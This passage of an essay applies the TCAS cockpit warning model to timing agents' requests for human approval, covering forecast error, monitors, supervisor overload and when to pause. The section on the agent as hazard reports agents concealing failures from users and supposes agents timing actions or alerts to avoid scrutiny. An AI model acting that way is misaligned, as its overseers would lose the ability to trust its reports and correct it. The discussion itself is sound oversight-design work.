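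If the agent can postpone the deletion by 20 minutes, that restores the original margin. Otherwise, about a fifth of cases will still go to the fallback even with a ready decision in the alert, so whoever wrote the fallback has in effect decided those cases in advance.

### Where would the countdown come from?

TCAS estimates the time left from range and closing speed, and an agent has no equivalent. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a system that can't estimate how long its own actions take can't schedule itself reliably.

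Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, measured the problem on 222 tasks. They asked three agents how long each task would take, then timed the agents in separate runs. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, depending on the model, and 63 to 83 per cent of them were too long.

The dangerous forecasts are the ones that are too long, because the step comes sooner than expected. If the 40-minute forecast in the example were too long by a factor of 2.6, the deletion would come after about 15 minutes. To allow for an error that large, the agent would have to send its first alert when the forecast was still 91 minutes. The comparison is approximate because the experiment covered whole tasks, not single steps.

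If a step can wait, scheduling it is better than forecasting it. The software around the agent can block the deletion until 35 minutes after the alert, which guarantees the minimum notice. The block should not depend on the agent's timekeeping. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set period, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of runs, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in only 4 per cent.

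When a hazard doesn't follow a schedule, a monitor can estimate its probability instead of the time until it occurs. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a monitor that learns from recorded runs how an agent moves between simplified states, such as "stove on, agent in the kitchen". It intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In driving tests, it gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning at a setting that produced no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds at stricter settings. These maximums are comparable with TCAS's warning times and might help someone at the wheel, but not someone who takes 25 minutes to answer.

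### The person is elsewhere and has not practised

Pilots are already in their seats when an alert sounds and have rehearsed the response, but an AI agent's supervisor may be asleep or in a meeting. Mitchell and colleagues also apply to AI an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the more its operator's skill and awareness fade, so the operator is least prepared when the system needs help.

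Longer notice can make up for distance, as the 25 minutes do in the example. Lack of practice is harder to fix. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running jobs. Teams could also add practice alerts. Training alone is not enough even in aviation, where many crews still respond to a resolution advisory late or too gently.

Sometimes no realistic amount of warning gives a person enough time to prepare and respond. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human is not a meaningful control if they arrive after the consequential change or receive the wrong evidence. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls a request that follows an irreversible act "notification rather than control". In such cases, a team should not count the person as a safeguard.

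### When the agent itself is the hazard

TCAS measures something outside the aircraft, whereas an agent may have to report on its own conduct. Its account may be wrong, and Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents concealed failures from their users. They also warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect could time its actions accordingly. If the agent also decided when to send alerts, it could send one when the person was least likely to read it carefully.

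A monitor separate from the agent should be able to trigger the alert. Wang and Wei's system needs only a record of the agent's observable behaviour, and Claude Code's classifier ignores the agent's explanations. For reviews after the event, Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking the agent's summaries against the raw logs.

TCAS is not fully independent, because it relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports. But an AI agent might adapt to the system that reads its reports, which a faulty transponder doesn't do.

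A monitor can detect what the agent has done but may not reveal what it plans to do next, so early notice may still require the agent's own plan. The plan could be used for the first alert, and the monitor could trigger the second if the agent's actions depart from the plan. A monitor also creates work. In a case study of air traffic control, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that warning tools take over some of the watching but leave people to work out why an alert came and whether it is genuine.

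### One person, many agents

A crew flies one aircraft, but one person may supervise a dozen agents. In the timing example, each request occupies the person for 10 minutes. If two arrive together, the second needs 45 minutes' notice, so 40 is no longer enough. A shared failure, such as a network outage, could trigger requests from every agent at once. Los Alamos National Laboratory calls the industrial version of this an "alarm avalanche". The cockpit remedy, which is to send one umbrella message for the common cause, should help here too.

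Ranking questions also becomes harder. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, prove that no priority score calculated separately for each task can always put the questions in the best order. In their example, the person can answer one question at a time while the other agents search records for their own answers. Task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75 per cent chance of finding the answer. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10 per cent chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first, at an expected cost of 6.100 against 6.135. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, at 7.360 against 7.650, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third task.

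The agents therefore need a shared queue that is managed as a whole. Wang and colleagues estimated how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, this reduced costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three standard rules for when to ask. However, their model assigns a fixed cost to each period of delay and has no deadline after which an answer is useless. It would need one to handle irreversible steps.

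### Can the agent just stop and wait?

Unlike an aircraft in flight, software can often pause. If pausing has no downside, the agent can stop before an irreversible step and wait as long as necessary, so precise timing matters much less. This is the strongest objection to copying the cockpit's staged alerts, and for much office work it is probably right. The pause has to come before the step, though. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off-switches and attempts to reverse an agent's actions may fail when the actions are irreversible.

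Early notice can still save time when waiting is safe. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking immediately, because the person can answer while it works. If the agent finds the answer first, it can withdraw the question. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes holding one action for a human while the agent continues with everything that doesn't depend on it.

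The Electric Elves assistants made mistakes when waiting for a user held up other people. At first, an assistant that had left a decision to its user would wait indefinitely, while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The researchers then limited the wait to five minutes. When that time ran out, one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

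Scerri and colleagues then modelled the choice mathematically. Suppose the agent waits for the person until time T and then decides for itself. The expected value is

∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [H − W(t)] dt + [1 − F(T)] × [A − W(T)]

H is the value of the person's decision and A the value of the agent's. W(t) is the cost of having waited until t, p(t) describes how likely the person is to answer at each moment, and F(T) is the probability of an answer by T. If H and A stay constant and each minute of waiting costs at least as much as the one before, differentiating with respect to T gives a simple rule. The agent should keep waiting as long as

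r × (H − A) > cost of waiting one more minute

r is the rate per minute at which people who have not yet answered give an answer. It is about 0.12 in the timing example, under the same assumption as before. If the person's decision is worth 100 units more than the agent's, the agent should keep waiting while each extra minute loses less than 12 units. If waiting loses nothing and the person's decision is better, the agent should wait indefinitely. The model also lets an agent accept a loss to move the deadline, for instance by postponing a meeting once by 15 minutes.

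In customer service, waiting can make human help less effective. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, found that human workers were much less able to restore service quality once a customer had become upset. Workers who stepped in before the system called them could resolve the problem and partly repair the customer's mood. The two results come from different groups of chats, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

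Waiting can also be dangerous if the agent has already started something that continues without it. Wang and Wei describe a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen. Their safety rule allows it to be away for at most ten minutes while the stove is on. If the robot stopped in the hallway to wait for an answer, it could exceed that limit. A safe fallback would be to turn off the stove, remotely if possible, and then wait.
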